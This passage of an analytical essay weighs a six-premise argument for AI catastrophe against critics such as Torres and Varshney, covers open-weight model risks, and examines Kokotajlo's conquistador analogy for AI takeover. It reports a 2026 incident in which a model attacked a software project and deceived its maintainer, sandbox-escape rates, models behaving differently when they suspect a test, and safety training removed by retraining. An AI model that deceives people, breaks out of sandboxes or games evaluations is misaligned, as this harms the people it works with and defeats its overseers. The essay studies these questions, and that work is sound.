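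Brennan concentrates on Torres and does not discuss the history of eugenics or the argument about testing. The reply is therefore effective against the idea of a single dangerous ideology but does not address the part of the paper most relevant to premise 4. Brennan also raises a practical problem for Torres, who supports a moratorium on AI research without explaining how anyone could enforce it except by threatening force.

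### Torres on whether AI could kill everyone

In Truthdig in June 2023, Torres wrote that everybody should care about human extinction, but not about "existential risk" in Bostrom's wider sense, which includes losing a future full of digital people. Torres had once found the arguments for extinction by AI "somewhat convincing", but now objected that there was "no plausible account" of how AI could cause it. Bostrom had suggested swarms of tiny machines that would strike everywhere at once, and Yudkowsky an engineered germ or microscopic replicators in the air. Torres thought such an extraordinary claim needed much better evidence.

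Safety writers might answer that a superintelligence would invent things people cannot imagine, just as a Neanderthal could not have imagined a smartphone. Torres replies that unknowable technology makes the discussion empty. If the machine is beyond human understanding, then so are its reasons for acting, and people have no more grounds to expect it to destroy them than to expect it not to.

This is a good reply to anyone who treats superintelligence as magic, but a weaker one to the claim that a much more capable opponent will usually win. A beginner who plays a chess champion can't predict the winning moves but can confidently expect to lose. The comparison is limited because chess players start with equal pieces, whereas people start with control of the power stations, laboratories and armies.

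In a footnote to the bioethics paper, Torres dismisses *AI 2027*, a much-discussed catastrophe scenario, as mostly science fiction, and observes that extra details make a story sound more believable while making it less likely to be true. This observation also weakens the demand for a detailed account, because it implies that the claim that a superintelligence would find some way to kill everyone is at least as probable as any particular story about how it would do so. Unconvincing stories are therefore weak evidence against the general claim.

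Torres also criticised arguments from expected value, which multiply the size of a loss by its probability. If the loss is large enough, even an absurd warning seems to justify action. For example, if somebody said that your next sneeze would destroy the universe, you would have a reason never to sneeze again. Gebru recalled at the 2023 event that, more than ten years earlier, someone who had been to an effective altruism conference had made this sort of argument about AI. But the best-known estimates of the risk from AI are not tiny. Torres cites Toby Ord's figure of about one in ten for an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI within a century, and Yudkowsky's of more than 95 percent. The sneeze example doesn't help a critic show that these estimates are too high.

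Torres no longer raised the objection about mechanisms when reviewing Yudkowsky and Soares's book in 2025. In Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, Torres agrees that an uncontrollable superintelligence "would probably annihilate everyone on Earth by default", much as people destroy ant colonies that are in the way of a road. Torres asks why anyone would expect humanity to last if a system could outmanoeuvre people in every important way. Torres specifies no weapon here, relying instead on the general advantage of a more capable agent, which Torres had not accepted as sufficient two years earlier.

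| Premise | Torres in 2023 | Torres in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build superhuman AI | Does not assess it | Thinks it is far off, but wants a ban on trying |
| 2 and 3. Goals and the drive for resources | Says the arguments may reflect the limits of human thinking | Expects destruction as a side effect of the system's actions |
| 4. Training does not reliably give the intended goals | Does not assess it | Doubts that any method could keep the system under control |
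| 5. It could overpower humanity | Finds no plausible account | Accepts it for an uncontrollable superintelligence |
| 6. Prevention deserves high priority | Calls the warnings a distraction from present harms | Wants a permanent ban |

The bioethics paper makes the change harder to date. It came out in July 2025, before the review. In it, Torres is "quite skeptical" of the doomers' position and cites the 2023 article in support. The journal had received the paper a year earlier, but the published version cites work from April 2025, so Torres revised it after submitting it.

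Most of this scepticism is compatible with the review. Someone can believe that a superintelligence would kill everyone and also that nobody is about to build one. The 2023 article is harder to reconcile with the review, because in that article Torres considered superintelligent AI and still found no plausible way for it to cause extinction. Torres doesn't mention the article in the review or explain the change. It seems most likely that Torres gave up the objection to premise 5 and kept the doubt about timing.

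### Whether anyone could control a superintelligence

Torres disagrees most sharply with Yudkowsky and Soares about whether a superintelligence can be controlled. Yudkowsky and Soares write that the problem of aligning one is "possible to solve in principle", and they want development to stop until researchers know how. Torres sees no reason to believe them and relies on a comparison by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. A system that keeps learning and rewriting its own code would need a "perpetual safety device" to guarantee that each new version was as safe as the last, and Yampolskiy thinks building one is as hopeless as building a perpetual motion machine.

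The comparison assumes that the risk of failure never falls, which would make failure almost certain in the end. For example, if a system has a 0.1 percent chance of losing its intended goals each time it rewrites itself, it has about a 37 percent chance of still having them after 1,000 rewrites and less than a 1 percent chance after 5,000.

But the risk might fall with each rewrite. If the first rewrite carried a 1 percent risk and each later one carried half the risk of the one before, the total would never reach 2 percent. Instrumental convergence is a reason to expect some decline, since a system that began with good goals would try to keep them and would get better at this as it grew more capable. This wouldn't help if developers had failed to give it good goals to begin with, which is the problem premise 4 describes.

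Physicists reject perpetual motion because it would violate the conservation of energy, and Torres cites no comparable law about AI. An uncontrollable system also doesn't have to be deadly. Parents cannot control an adult daughter, but she may still treat them well. To conclude that annihilation is "inevitable", Torres would have to show that an uncontrolled superintelligence could not go on caring about people. Yudkowsky and Soares also have a burden of proof, because a problem can be solvable in principle without anyone solving it in time.

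All three want companies to stop now, but because of this dispute, Yudkowsky and Soares would eventually lift the ban, while Torres would keep it permanently.

### Posthumans and the meaning of "humanity"

Much of Torres's review accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of concealing what they mean by "humanity". Torres distinguishes "terminal extinction", in which *Homo sapiens* dies out, from "final extinction", in which it also leaves no posthuman successors. Most readers would take a warning about human extinction to mean that our species will disappear. According to Torres, Yudkowsky and Soares care only about final extinction, so they would be content for the species to disappear if the right digital beings replaced it.

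Some prominent longtermists define "humanity" broadly. Torres quotes Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, who count as "human" any descendants of comparable moral status, even if they aren't biological. Bostrom's phrase "Earth-originating intelligent life" is broader still, and an AI that had killed everyone might qualify. People who agree that "humanity" must survive may therefore disagree about which outcomes would count as survival. Torres acknowledges, however, that someone who uses the broad definition can still call the killing of eight billion people a horrible catastrophe.

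Torres's clearest evidence about Yudkowsky and Soares themselves comes from a 2024 MIRI report, which says that never building smarter-than-human systems "would be tragic" and that humanity should build them "only once we know how to do so safely". Readers of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* could easily conclude that the two never want anyone to build such systems. Torres is right that readers should know about the longer-term hope of building them safely.

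The rest comes from Yudkowsky's conversations, some of which Torres quotes with omissions. Yudkowsky told the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram that he was not worried about "being replaced by a better organism", but worried that the replacement would not be better. He told Daniel Faggella, whom Torres calls an outright extinctionist, that he would sacrifice all of humanity if this were the only reliable way to create superintelligences that cared about each other and had fun. Torres also reports his caveat that people do not face this choice.

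In another conversation, Yudkowsky imagined a happy future of "beings of light" living in computers, and mused about clearing people off the Earth and keeping it as a park. He also questioned whether it would be ethical to keep having ordinary human children. But in the same conversation, he said he saw the case for letting people who already exist choose eternal youth without upgrading their brains, which does not fit Torres's reading that he would simply eliminate everyone.

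These remarks support the narrower charge that Yudkowsky does not think the survival of *Homo sapiens* matters most and would welcome some kinds of successor. They are poor evidence of Soares's views, because none of them are his. Not every safety campaigner hopes for such a successor. Torres borrows the term "digital eugenics" from Max Tegmark, citing a 2024 talk, *Why we should build tool AI, not AGI*, yet Globaia's guide to the bundle lists Tegmark's Future of Life Institute among the longtermist organisations. This supports Brennan's complaint that Torres lumps people together.

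The charge is also awkward for Torres's own ethics. On an equivalence view, extinction would not be bad if everyone freely decided to have no children and nobody suffered or died early. If people chose this while digital successors took over, Torres would need some other reason to object. In the bioethics paper, Torres also sympathizes with a "humanist" view on which something of value would be lost with the species, and this could provide that reason. A simpler objection is that powerful people would probably not leave the choice to everyone else.

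None of this affects the five premises about AI. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a takeover to kill every human and leave nothing they would value, which would count as extinction under either definition. The choice of definition does affect what people are asked to protect in premise 6, and it extends the decolonial complaint about the word "humanity". Wynter asks which living people the word leaves out. Under a posthuman definition, every people now alive could vanish and somebody would still call the result a success for humanity. Torres had already complained in 2023 that longtermists describe this future with almost no reference to non-Western perspectives, such as those of Muslims or Afrofuturists. A safety writer could answer part of the complaint by stating whose survival they mean.

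### The evidence at the end of 2026

Nobody has built a superintelligence, but Torres's view that one is nowhere near has become harder to defend. In October 2025, Mazeika and colleagues introduced the *Remote Labor Index*, which gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5 percent. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that its new model scored 41.3 percent. In October 2026, another Anthropic model found, without human input, the core algorithm for refuting the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central conjecture about how hard certain logic problems are. Anthropic published the result as *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*.

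The same models still perform unevenly. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, the research group Epoch AI (November 2026) tried six of them on its own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of employees on any task, and in research they tended to reuse existing ideas. Forecasts also vary widely. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (November 2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years. In a debate Patel published the same month, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median estimate of 2040 for full automation.

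These results strengthen premise 1 if "capable" means good at intellectual work. They are weaker evidence for premise 5, which requires that a machine could achieve its goals in the world even when people resist it.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, provided evidence for premise 4 in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). During a security test that July, an Anthropic model attacked a real software project and used deception to pressure its maintainer. According to the institute, no harm resulted. When researchers replayed the scenario, the model attacked no less often when told that its target was a real, unrelated person. But when they asked it separately, it often said that such an attack would be harmful.

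So the model could identify the harm and still go ahead, which is roughly what defenders of the orthogonality thesis mean when they say that a machine might understand morality without caring about it. But describing an act as harmful may require little understanding. The test also ran with internet access and without the model's cybersecurity safeguards, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026). The incident does little to support premise 3, since deceiving one person during a task is very different from seeking resources and power whatever the goal.

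Newer Anthropic models attacked less often in the same scenario, which suggests that developers can reduce at least some failures once they know about them. Anthropic's own tests of whether models reach outside a deliberately weakened sandbox also showed improvement. The rate fell from 39 percent of scenarios for Mythos 5 to 3.1 percent for Mythos 5.2, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, November 2026). Such an improvement would be unexpected if control were hopeless at every level of ability. But in both cases the newer models' outputs also mentioned more often that the scenario might be a test, so some of the improvement may disappear outside tests. This gives Gebru and Torres another reason to doubt safety tests, although their own argument was about the lack of a defined task.

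In October 2026, the evaluation group METR published its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause such harm. It gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

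METR's judgement counts against premise 5 for the models of mid-2026 but leaves it open for more capable ones. It supports premise 4 only in part. METR did not conclude that the models had dangerous goals, but it was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk. The findings also don't settle whether anyone could control a superintelligence, because they come from systems that METR thinks were too weak to cause a catastrophe.

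## Varshney: aligning AI without a single universal morality

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and METR test whether AI models do what their developers intend. Kush Varshney of IBM objects to what the developers intend. He argues that a few companies teach their models one mostly Western morality and impose it on everyone who uses them. His argument builds on a 2020 paper, as does much decolonial work on AI.

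### Mohamed, Png and Isaac's three tactics

Mohamed, Png and Isaac (2020) apply Quijano's account of coloniality to the AI industry in *Decolonial AI*. Mohamed and Isaac worked at DeepMind, which is trying to build AGI. *Decolonial AI* compares technology companies to "metropoles", the centres from which empires governed, and places ordinary users at the periphery. One of its examples is Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy that tried out its tools on Nigerian and Kenyan elections, partly because data protection law was weaker there than in Britain.

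Mohamed and colleagues propose three tactics. Engineers should adopt a "critical technical practice", questioning the assumptions and power relations in their work as they do it rather than in a later review. People at the centre should learn from people at the periphery, which they call reverse tutelage. For example, people affected by a model that scored comments for toxicity exposed its limitations, and its developers improved later versions. Finally, developers should replace benevolence with solidarity, by supporting grassroots groups and giving communities ways to contest or reverse the systems that affect them.

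Mohamed and colleagues say very little about catastrophe. They mention the Asilomar principles, 2017 guidelines that dealt with autonomous weapons and the safety of AGI, and call both "critical issues". They object that the guidelines ignored whose values AI would represent and who would suffer first. They do not discuss extinction or takeover, so anyone who cites the paper against the catastrophe argument is going beyond what it says.

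They come closest to the argument in a paragraph on technical safety, which describes a gap between what people want a system to do and what it does. This gap is the problem behind premise 4. They then ask who gets to decide what the system should do, and want researchers to consider both issues together.

### How training passes on one company's morality

*Decolonial AI Alignment* (Varshney, 2024) keeps the comparison with metropoles. Earlier decolonial writers described five ways AI continues colonial patterns, including surveillance and the extraction of labour and data. Varshney adds a sixth, moral absolutism, in which a powerful company treats its ethics as correct for everybody. He uses "alignment" to mean almost anything developers do to shape a language model's behaviour once it can produce fluent text.

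One method is human feedback, in which workers judge which of a model's answers are better and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Many of these workers live in poor communities, but according to Varshney, the firms that employ them keep their values out of the model by requiring them to judge as the client would and withholding pay from those who don't.

A company can also write a "constitution", a list of principles that another AI model uses to judge the answers. Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude drew on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Varshney objects that the company chose the principles, that the communities using the model cannot debate them, and that the principles apply regardless of context. This is a fair complaint about the procedure, but it doesn't show that the principles are bad. A universal rule can protect the people whom colonisers harmed,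 as a ban on slavery does.

System prompts are standing instructions that accompany whatever a user types. Businesses that build on a closed model can often add their own, but Varshney considers this superficial because these instructions cannot undo what the model's developer has already taught it. He also thinks that words such as "helpful" and "harmless" hide the real choices because they don't specify who is helped or who decides what counts as harm.

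All these methods require someone to state values as instructions. Varshney points out that Hindu tradition mostly teaches morality through stories, including stories told in painting and dance. Language models are trained on vast numbers of stories, but he knew of no company that started from stories when teaching a model how to behave.

### Common and context-specific duty

Varshney's alternative starts from the Hindu idea of dharma, or right conduct. Everyone shares some duties (sādhāraṇa-dharma), such as telling the truth and not harming living beings. Other duties (viśeṣa-dharma) depend on a person's role, relationships and situation. A soldier can believe in not harming others and still kill an enemy in battle. A doctor can value truth but lie to a patient to spare them a shock.

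The common duties still apply, so this view does not permit everything. It is also closer to some Western ethics than Varshney suggests. "Tell the truth unless a lie would prevent serious harm" is a universal rule, yet it requires different things of the doctor and the witness in court. The more important disagreement is over who decides when an exception applies, and Varshney wants the community that uses a model to decide.

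But communities have their own hierarchies. Varshney acknowledges that critics of Hindu society point to the oppression of Dalits, whom the caste system places at the bottom, and that Hindu nationalists have used decolonial arguments to justify anti-Muslim vigilantism. He rejects this use of decolonial theory and suggests mathematical methods for combining conflicting values. But he does not say which common duties, if any, a community may never override. Without such a limit, a model that faithfully expressed local values could help a local majority dominate everyone else.

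### The proposed architecture

Varshney sets out four requirements for decolonial alignment:

- The people who build applications can adjust the model to their users' values and to local regulation.
- Values come from the communities that will use the model, and nobody assumes that they are universal.
- People can express values in forms other than commandments.
- The methods are cheap and accessible enough for these communities to use.

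He explains the last requirement with a story from the *Mahābhārata*. Ekalavya, a tribal youth, becomes the world's best archer by practising in front of a statue of a teacher who had refused him. The teacher then demands Ekalavya's right thumb as a fee, which leaves him unable to shoot. Open access to a model is similarly worth little to people who cannot afford the computers needed to change it.

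The technical proposal therefore relies on an inexpensive training method called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. A language model's weights are large grids of numbers, and ordinary retraining changes all of them. LoRA leaves them unchanged and adds a correction made by multiplying two much thinner grids. For example, a 4,000-by-4,000 grid holds 16 million numbers. Multiplying a 4,000-by-8 grid by an 8-by-4,000 grid produces a correction of the same size, but training sets only the 64,000 numbers in the two thin grids, or 0.4 percent as many.

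Each community could store its values in one or more of these corrections, called adapters, and share them in a public library. When someone asked the model a question, a program called an orchestrator would choose which adapters to apply based on the question and a description of the social context. It would learn from feedback which choices worked in which situations. Communities could revise their adapters after debate.

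Researchers had demonstrated such an orchestrator in simpler systems but not with language models. Varshney also admits that nobody has ready-made tests for harms specific to one context. This gap is serious because an orchestrator that misidentified the situation could apply the soldier's duties to the doctor.

### Two problems called alignment

Varshney's best example of local adaptation is UlizaLlama. Jacaranda Health, an organisation working in East Africa, made it by training Meta's Llama 2 on more Kiswahili text and teaching it to answer questions about health, farming and other local topics. It was a step towards a language model for the organisation's maternal health service.

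Suppose mothers, nurses and elders in one district agree on how such a model should answer. It should include the family in a discussion if the woman wants that, respect local customs, and send anyone with dangerous bleeding to a clinic at once. The developers then train it on users' ratings. Frightened people give high ratings to reassuring answers, so the model learns to reassure. It then tells a woman who is bleeding heavily to rest, even though the community had agreed that it should send her to a clinic.

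Suppose engineers learn to make a model follow any instructions perfectly, and a company in California writes the instructions. The model tells every woman to make her decisions alone and to call her own doctor. This advice is useless in a district with one clinic and hardly any doctors, so the model fails the community there even though it does exactly what its developers intended.

Varshney mainly addresses the problem of whose values a system should follow, for which safety writers have their own proposals. Premise 4 concerns a different problem, how to make a system reliably follow any values. A community could fully control the choice of values and still be unable to trust its model to follow them. A few companies could also choose values for the whole world and have models that follow them reliably. Varshney notes that "alignment" has no fixed meaning, and this makes it easy to mistake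 progress on one problem for progress on the other.

The two problems do affect each other. A Kenyan nurse may notice a dangerous answer in Kiswahili that a distant developer would miss, so local participation can improve reliability. But Varshney's architecture would also give testers more to check. If the orchestrator could apply 50 adapters singly or in pairs, there would be 1,275 combinations.

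Varshney mentions human extinction only in his final paragraph and a footnote to it. He describes AI safety as the attempt to prevent extinction in the distant future, and suggests that it may differ from AI ethics only in how much weight it gives to future lives. This overlooks safety writers who expect a catastrophe within decades that would kill people now alive. He says his approach would allow AI systems that listen to vulnerable communities and do not lead humanity to extinction, "as remote a possibility as that seems".

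Varshney gives no reason for thinking it remote and does not explain how local values would prevent it. A model with excellent adapters could still pursue goals that nobody intended, and the proposal contains no new method for detecting this.

The footnote is more original. Varshney writes that it is "not obvious" how extinction relates to brahman, the ultimate reality in Hindu thought, and ātman, the self that persists from one life to the next, but does not pursue the question. If selves outlast the body, extinction may not be the final loss that Bostrom describes, which would bear on premise 6. Killing eight billion people would still violate the common duty not to harm living beings.

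### Open models and the charge of paternalism

Jacaranda Health could make UlizaLlama only because Meta had let people download the weights of Llama 2. Models released this way are called open-weight, and Varshney's proposal depends on them. He discloses that his employer belongs to the AI Alliance, a group that promotes open AI.

Varshney and his opponents agree that further training can remove whatever restraint a developer has taught a model. Varshney sees this as a way for communities to escape a foreign company's morality. Safety writers reply that it lets anyone remove the safeguards, and that the altered copies endanger people far beyond the community that wanted to retrain the model. Varshney cites research suggesting that open models add little to existing risk, and also says that "dismantling these kinds of paternalistic arguments" is itself decolonial work.

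Paternalism ordinarily means restricting people for their own good. A company would be paternalistic if it stopped its model from discussing contraception because it thought women in another country could not handle the subject. The word does not fit a restriction meant to protect other people. Someone who used a retrained model to help create a pathogen would endanger millions who never agreed to the risk, many of them in countries with few hospitals. Varshney could say that companies in rich countries should not decide alone which dangers justify a restriction. That objection is better, but it does not address how large the danger is.

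### What open models add, and what they put at risk

The benefits Varshney describes are real. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, communities in poorer regions risk being excluded from AI's benefits without open weights, because training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. People can adapt an open model to a neglected language and run it on their own machines, so a clinic doesn't have to send patients' data abroad. Open weights also help with premise 4, because outside researchers can study a model's internal workings. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that the release of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 enabled independent safety research of this kind.

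As evidence of harm, the same review reports that people have altered thousands of open language models specifically to disable their safeguards, and that altered open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Developers can do little about such changes after releasing an open model. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o, then restored the previous version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done the same for its open model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month.

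Communities may also lose safeguards they want to keep. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that retraining a model on harmless data can accidentally weaken its safety training. A health organisation that taught a model Kiswahili might therefore make it more likely to give dangerous medical advice. If the original developer later fixed a fault, the organisation would have to learn of the fix and install it.

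The potential harm grows as models become more capable. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the best open models four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking tasks, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports AISI's warning that defenders have less time to prepare. Defenders can also run these models on their own systems to search for weaknesses, so a smaller gap does not by itself show that attackers gain more than defenders.

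Varshney's source for the claim that open models add little risk dates from 2023, when models were much weaker. The claim also depends on what new models are compared with. Each may be only slightly more dangerous than those already available, but the increases accumulate. If each of ten releases raised the risk by 5 percent over the one before, the total increase would be 63 percent.

Most of this evidence concerns people who misuse AI, whereas the catastrophe argument is about AI that acts on unintended goals. Tse and colleagues found no substantial evidence that open release makes loss of control more likely than closed release does. They work for Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases open models and so has an interest in this conclusion. Their finding is still a useful correction to anyone who treats every danger of open models as support for the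 catastrophe argument.

The finding might not hold for much more capable systems. A company can shut down a closed model that starts to act against people, as long as the model has not copied itself elsewhere. Nobody can recall an open model from every computer that holds it, so open release would make premise 5 somewhat easier to satisfy. Kraus's reply to premise 5 applies here too, because wide access to capable AI would also give a hostile system more capable opponents.

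### Local adaptation with shared limits

A compromise would let communities retrain models freely while keeping a few limits in place for everyone. Filters that check questions and answers cannot enforce those limits, because anybody who has the weights can switch the filters off. Safety training is not much harder to remove. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, published that November, describes attempts to make models resist harmful retraining and reports that fewer than 100 examples can undo them.

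Removing dangerous material from a model's initial training data seems to work better. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained small models without biology text that could help someone make a weapon. The models resisted attempts to teach them the missing knowledge with up to 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of such text, more than ten times what earlier methods had withstood. Their unrelated abilities did not suffer. Jacaranda Health used 322 million tokens of Kiswahili to make UlizaLlama, so this kind of limit on a model's knowledge might well survive retraining on the scale a community needs.

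This kind of limit has several weaknesses. O'Brien and colleagues found that their models could still use dangerous information when somebody supplied it, for example through a search tool. Casper and colleagues report that filtering had little effect on gpt-oss, and that it works better on whole fields of knowledge than on general tendencies, such as toxicity or willingness to refuse harmful requests. Filtering therefore offers little help with premise 4, since nobody knows which texts to remove to stop a model from developing unintended goals.

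Deciding what to remove also raises again the decolonial question of who decides. O'Brien and colleagues' stricter filter discarded more than 8 percent of the documents, many of them harmless. A clinic facing an outbreak might need some of the biology that was removed. Filters are also hard to extend to other languages. One that worked well in English could miss dangerous text in Kiswahili or discard useful advice.

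Developers can also release a model in stages. Z.AI first let selected security organisations examine its GLM-5.3 model, then widened access, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, Thinking Machines, another company that favours openness, calls safe open models "public goods" but also supports staged release. It is studying whether developers can separate dangerous abilities from general intelligence. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) and CFG's *Can open weight models ever be safe* recommend stricter conditions for more capable models. CFG expects that developers might eventually give some weights only to verified users for approved purposes.

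For most of the uses Varshney has in mind, the conflict is smaller than his language suggests. A maternal health service does not need the most capable model, and Tse and colleagues recommend only light measures for models well behind the leading ones. The dispute is harder to settle for the most capable models, because a rule that gave poorer countries only older systems would protect the existing hierarchy, even if its sole purpose were safety.

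Varshney could accept some shared limits without giving up his principles, because not harming living beings is already one of his common duties. A ban on helping people make biological weapons would still let communities decide how a health model should speak to families or when it should give bad news. He would have good reason to reject limits that companies set alone, since one of his objections to existing filters is that communities cannot change them.

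Safety writers who worry mainly about misuse could also accept this arrangement if the limits withstood deliberate attack. Yudkowsky and Soares would not accept it for superintelligence, because they think nobody yet knows how to make such a system safe, whether its weights are open or closed.

Governments have some reason to agree on limits, since open models cross borders easily. The 2026 Singapore Consensus on AI safety research calls managing their risks an "area of mutual interest". But this shared interest does not give every country a say in what the limits are. If an East African health organisation had to ask a Californian company for permission to download a model, under rules that no African had helped write, it could reasonably call the arrangement colonial even if the rules were sensible.

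## The conquest of the Americas as a model for AI takeover

Safety writers also use colonial history, but they use it to support premise 5, that an AI system with unintended goals could overpower humanity. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the team behind *AI 2027*, argues from three early sixteenth-century conquests that a small group with modest advantages can quickly overpower a much larger society.

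Kokotajlo was answering people who thought that an AI system starting in one laboratory would need almost godlike powers to take over, because it would have to be stronger than the rest of the world combined. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with a few hundred men, and the capital, Tenochtitlan, fell two years later. Francisco Pizarro defeated the Incas in the 1530s. Between 1506 and 1513, Afonso de Albuquerque seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, usually with about a thousand soldiers. Kokotajlo had never heard of Afonso, but the first two cases led him to expect a third, so he looked for one.

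In Kokotajlo's account, none of the three had overwhelming technology. In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a talk he gave a few months later, he mentions guns that took two minutes to reload and Spaniards who swapped their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour because it was more comfortable and almost as good. The invaders also fought among themselves and knew little about the places they attacked. Kokotajlo concludes that they must also have had better strategy and diplomacy, learned from earlier conquests. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have taken over Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them and left.

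Yudkowsky and Soares's comparison with a cavalry regiment of 1825 facing a modern army assumes an enormous gap in technology. Kokotajlo's comparison with the conquest of the Americas would support premise 5 more strongly if it were sound, because it suggests that a small gap might be enough. It would also partly answer Torres's 2023 demand for a plausible account of takeover, since it doesn't depend on microscopic machines. But Kokotajlo says that his cases don't "prove anything about AI", and he wrote the essay before he had read much history.

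### Counting the armies in Mexico

Historians have been challenging the story of a few hundred Spaniards defeating an empire for more than twenty years. Dyck (2024), in *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography*, reviews eight recent books and calls the question of how so few Spaniards won "misleading", because most of those who fought on their side were not Spanish. The best-known of these historians is Matthew Restall. Kirkus Reviews reports his estimates that 200 Indigenous soldiers fought the Mexica (the people of Tenochtitlan, often called Aztecs) for every Spaniard, and that this combined force was four to five times larger than the enemy's.

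Some historians dispute Restall's numbers. In *Cuando Moctezuma conoció a Cortés*, a hostile review of one of Restall's books, Grunberg (2022) corrects his count of the Spaniards and accuses him of shrinking Tenochtitlan to make his balance of forces more believable. Camilla Townsend, whose *Burying the White Gods* (2003) defends the importance of technology, gives the city about four times as many people as Restall does. The table's figures for deaths from disease come from *Megadrought and Megadeath in 16th Century Mexico* (Acuna-Soto, Stahle and colleagues, 2002).

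| Quantity | Estimates |
|---|---|
| Spaniards who left Cuba with Cortés | 450 (Restall); almost 600 (Grunberg) |
| Spaniards in the whole war | 3,000 (Restall); about 2,100 (Grunberg) |
| Spaniards at the muster of April 1521 | about 900 (Cortés) |
| Indigenous soldiers per Spaniard | 49, if allies were 98 percent of the army (Kokotajlo); 200 (Restall) |
| People in Tenochtitlan | 60,000 (Restall); 250,000 (Townsend) |
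| Deaths from smallpox, 1519–20 | 5–8 million (Acuna-Soto and colleagues) |
| Deaths in the epidemics that began in 1545 and 1576 | 7–17 million (Acuna-Soto and colleagues) |

With 900 Spaniards, the attacking army would have numbered about 181,000 by Restall's ratio and about 45,000 by Kokotajlo's 98 percent. If Townsend's larger figure for the city's population is right and a quarter of its people could fight, there would have been 62,500 defenders. The attackers would then have outnumbered the defenders almost three to one by Restall's ratio, but would have had fewer soldiers by Kokotajlo's figure. On either estimate, Spaniards made up at most 2 percent of the army.

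Kokotajlo said after his talk that the conquistadors had beaten empires ten thousand times their size. That comparison leaves out the conquistadors' allies, some of whom came from the empires themselves. He had first hoped to derive from it a general multiplier for how far a group's real strength exceeds its strength on paper, but he gave up the idea when a listener pointed out that each conquest can help with the next.

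Disease did less to decide the war than its death toll suggests. *Towards a Comprehensive Definition of Pandemics and Strategies for Prevention* puts the population before the conquest at 25 million, one of the higher estimates. At that figure, smallpox would have killed between a fifth and a third of the people within months. It also killed Moctezuma's successor, Cuitláhuac, and spared most of the Spaniards. But Townsend points out that it weakened the Spaniards' allies as well. If an epidemic kills a third of the soldiers on each side, the ratio between the armies stays the same. Readers objected that Kokotajlo had neglected disease. He conceded that his lesson might hold only in times of chaos, but withdrew the concession after reading three books on the subject. He also argues that disease played no part in Afonso's victories.

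The later epidemics, which began more than twenty years after Tenochtitlan fell, probably killed more people than the smallpox of 1519–20. Acuna-Soto and colleagues think a local virus caused them, and that drought and a forced-labour system that left people hungry and exhausted made it deadlier. Most of the deaths may therefore have come after the survivors had lost control of their society. This matters for the dispute over whether an AI takeover would mean extinction, because a takeover that began with few deaths could still leave people unable to prevent a later disaster.

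### How large the Spanish advantage was

Townsend agrees that the Spaniards needed allies, since on their own they would have starved or faced too many enemies. But she thinks their technology gave them such an advantage that they, or an expedition soon after them, were bound to win. Crossbow bolts went through cotton armour, and three horses could turn a desperate fight into a rout. By Cortés's account, he did not lose a Spaniard until several weeks into his final campaign.

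Townsend considers ships even more important than weapons. Seven arrived with men and supplies in mid-1520 and three more in early 1521, so the Spaniards could replace their losses. During the siege, the Mexica captured and sacrificed about forty Spaniards, and many of the Spaniards' allies left. In Cortés's narrative, the allies came back just after messengers brought gunpowder, crossbows and news of another ship.

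If Townsend is right, Mexico is a poor example of what Kokotajlo wants to show. He describes the conquerors' technological advantage as modest and says they succeeded more or less without support from home. In Townsend's account, the Spaniards had a large advantage and a supply line across the Atlantic. Her account might still fit an AI system that could copy itself, because with enough computers it could reinforce itself even faster.

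Other historians give technology less credit. R. Alan Covey's history of the conquest of Peru, one of the books in Dyck's review, describes Incas capturing horses and forcing Spanish prisoners to make gunpowder. This disagreement leaves the size of the advantage uncertain, but Kokotajlo's lesson depends on it being small.

A different problem with the evidence for superior cunning is that much of it comes from Cortés. He told his king that Moctezuma had willingly accepted Spanish rule, and claimed to have then taken him prisoner and governed through him for months. Townsend thinks Cortés had legal reasons to say so. The king could annex only land that submitted voluntarily or that he won in a just war, and Cortés had sailed from Cuba without the governor's permission. For most of those months, she argues, the Spaniards were guests who depended on the city for food. When the food later stopped,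 their horses ate the straw mats on the floor.

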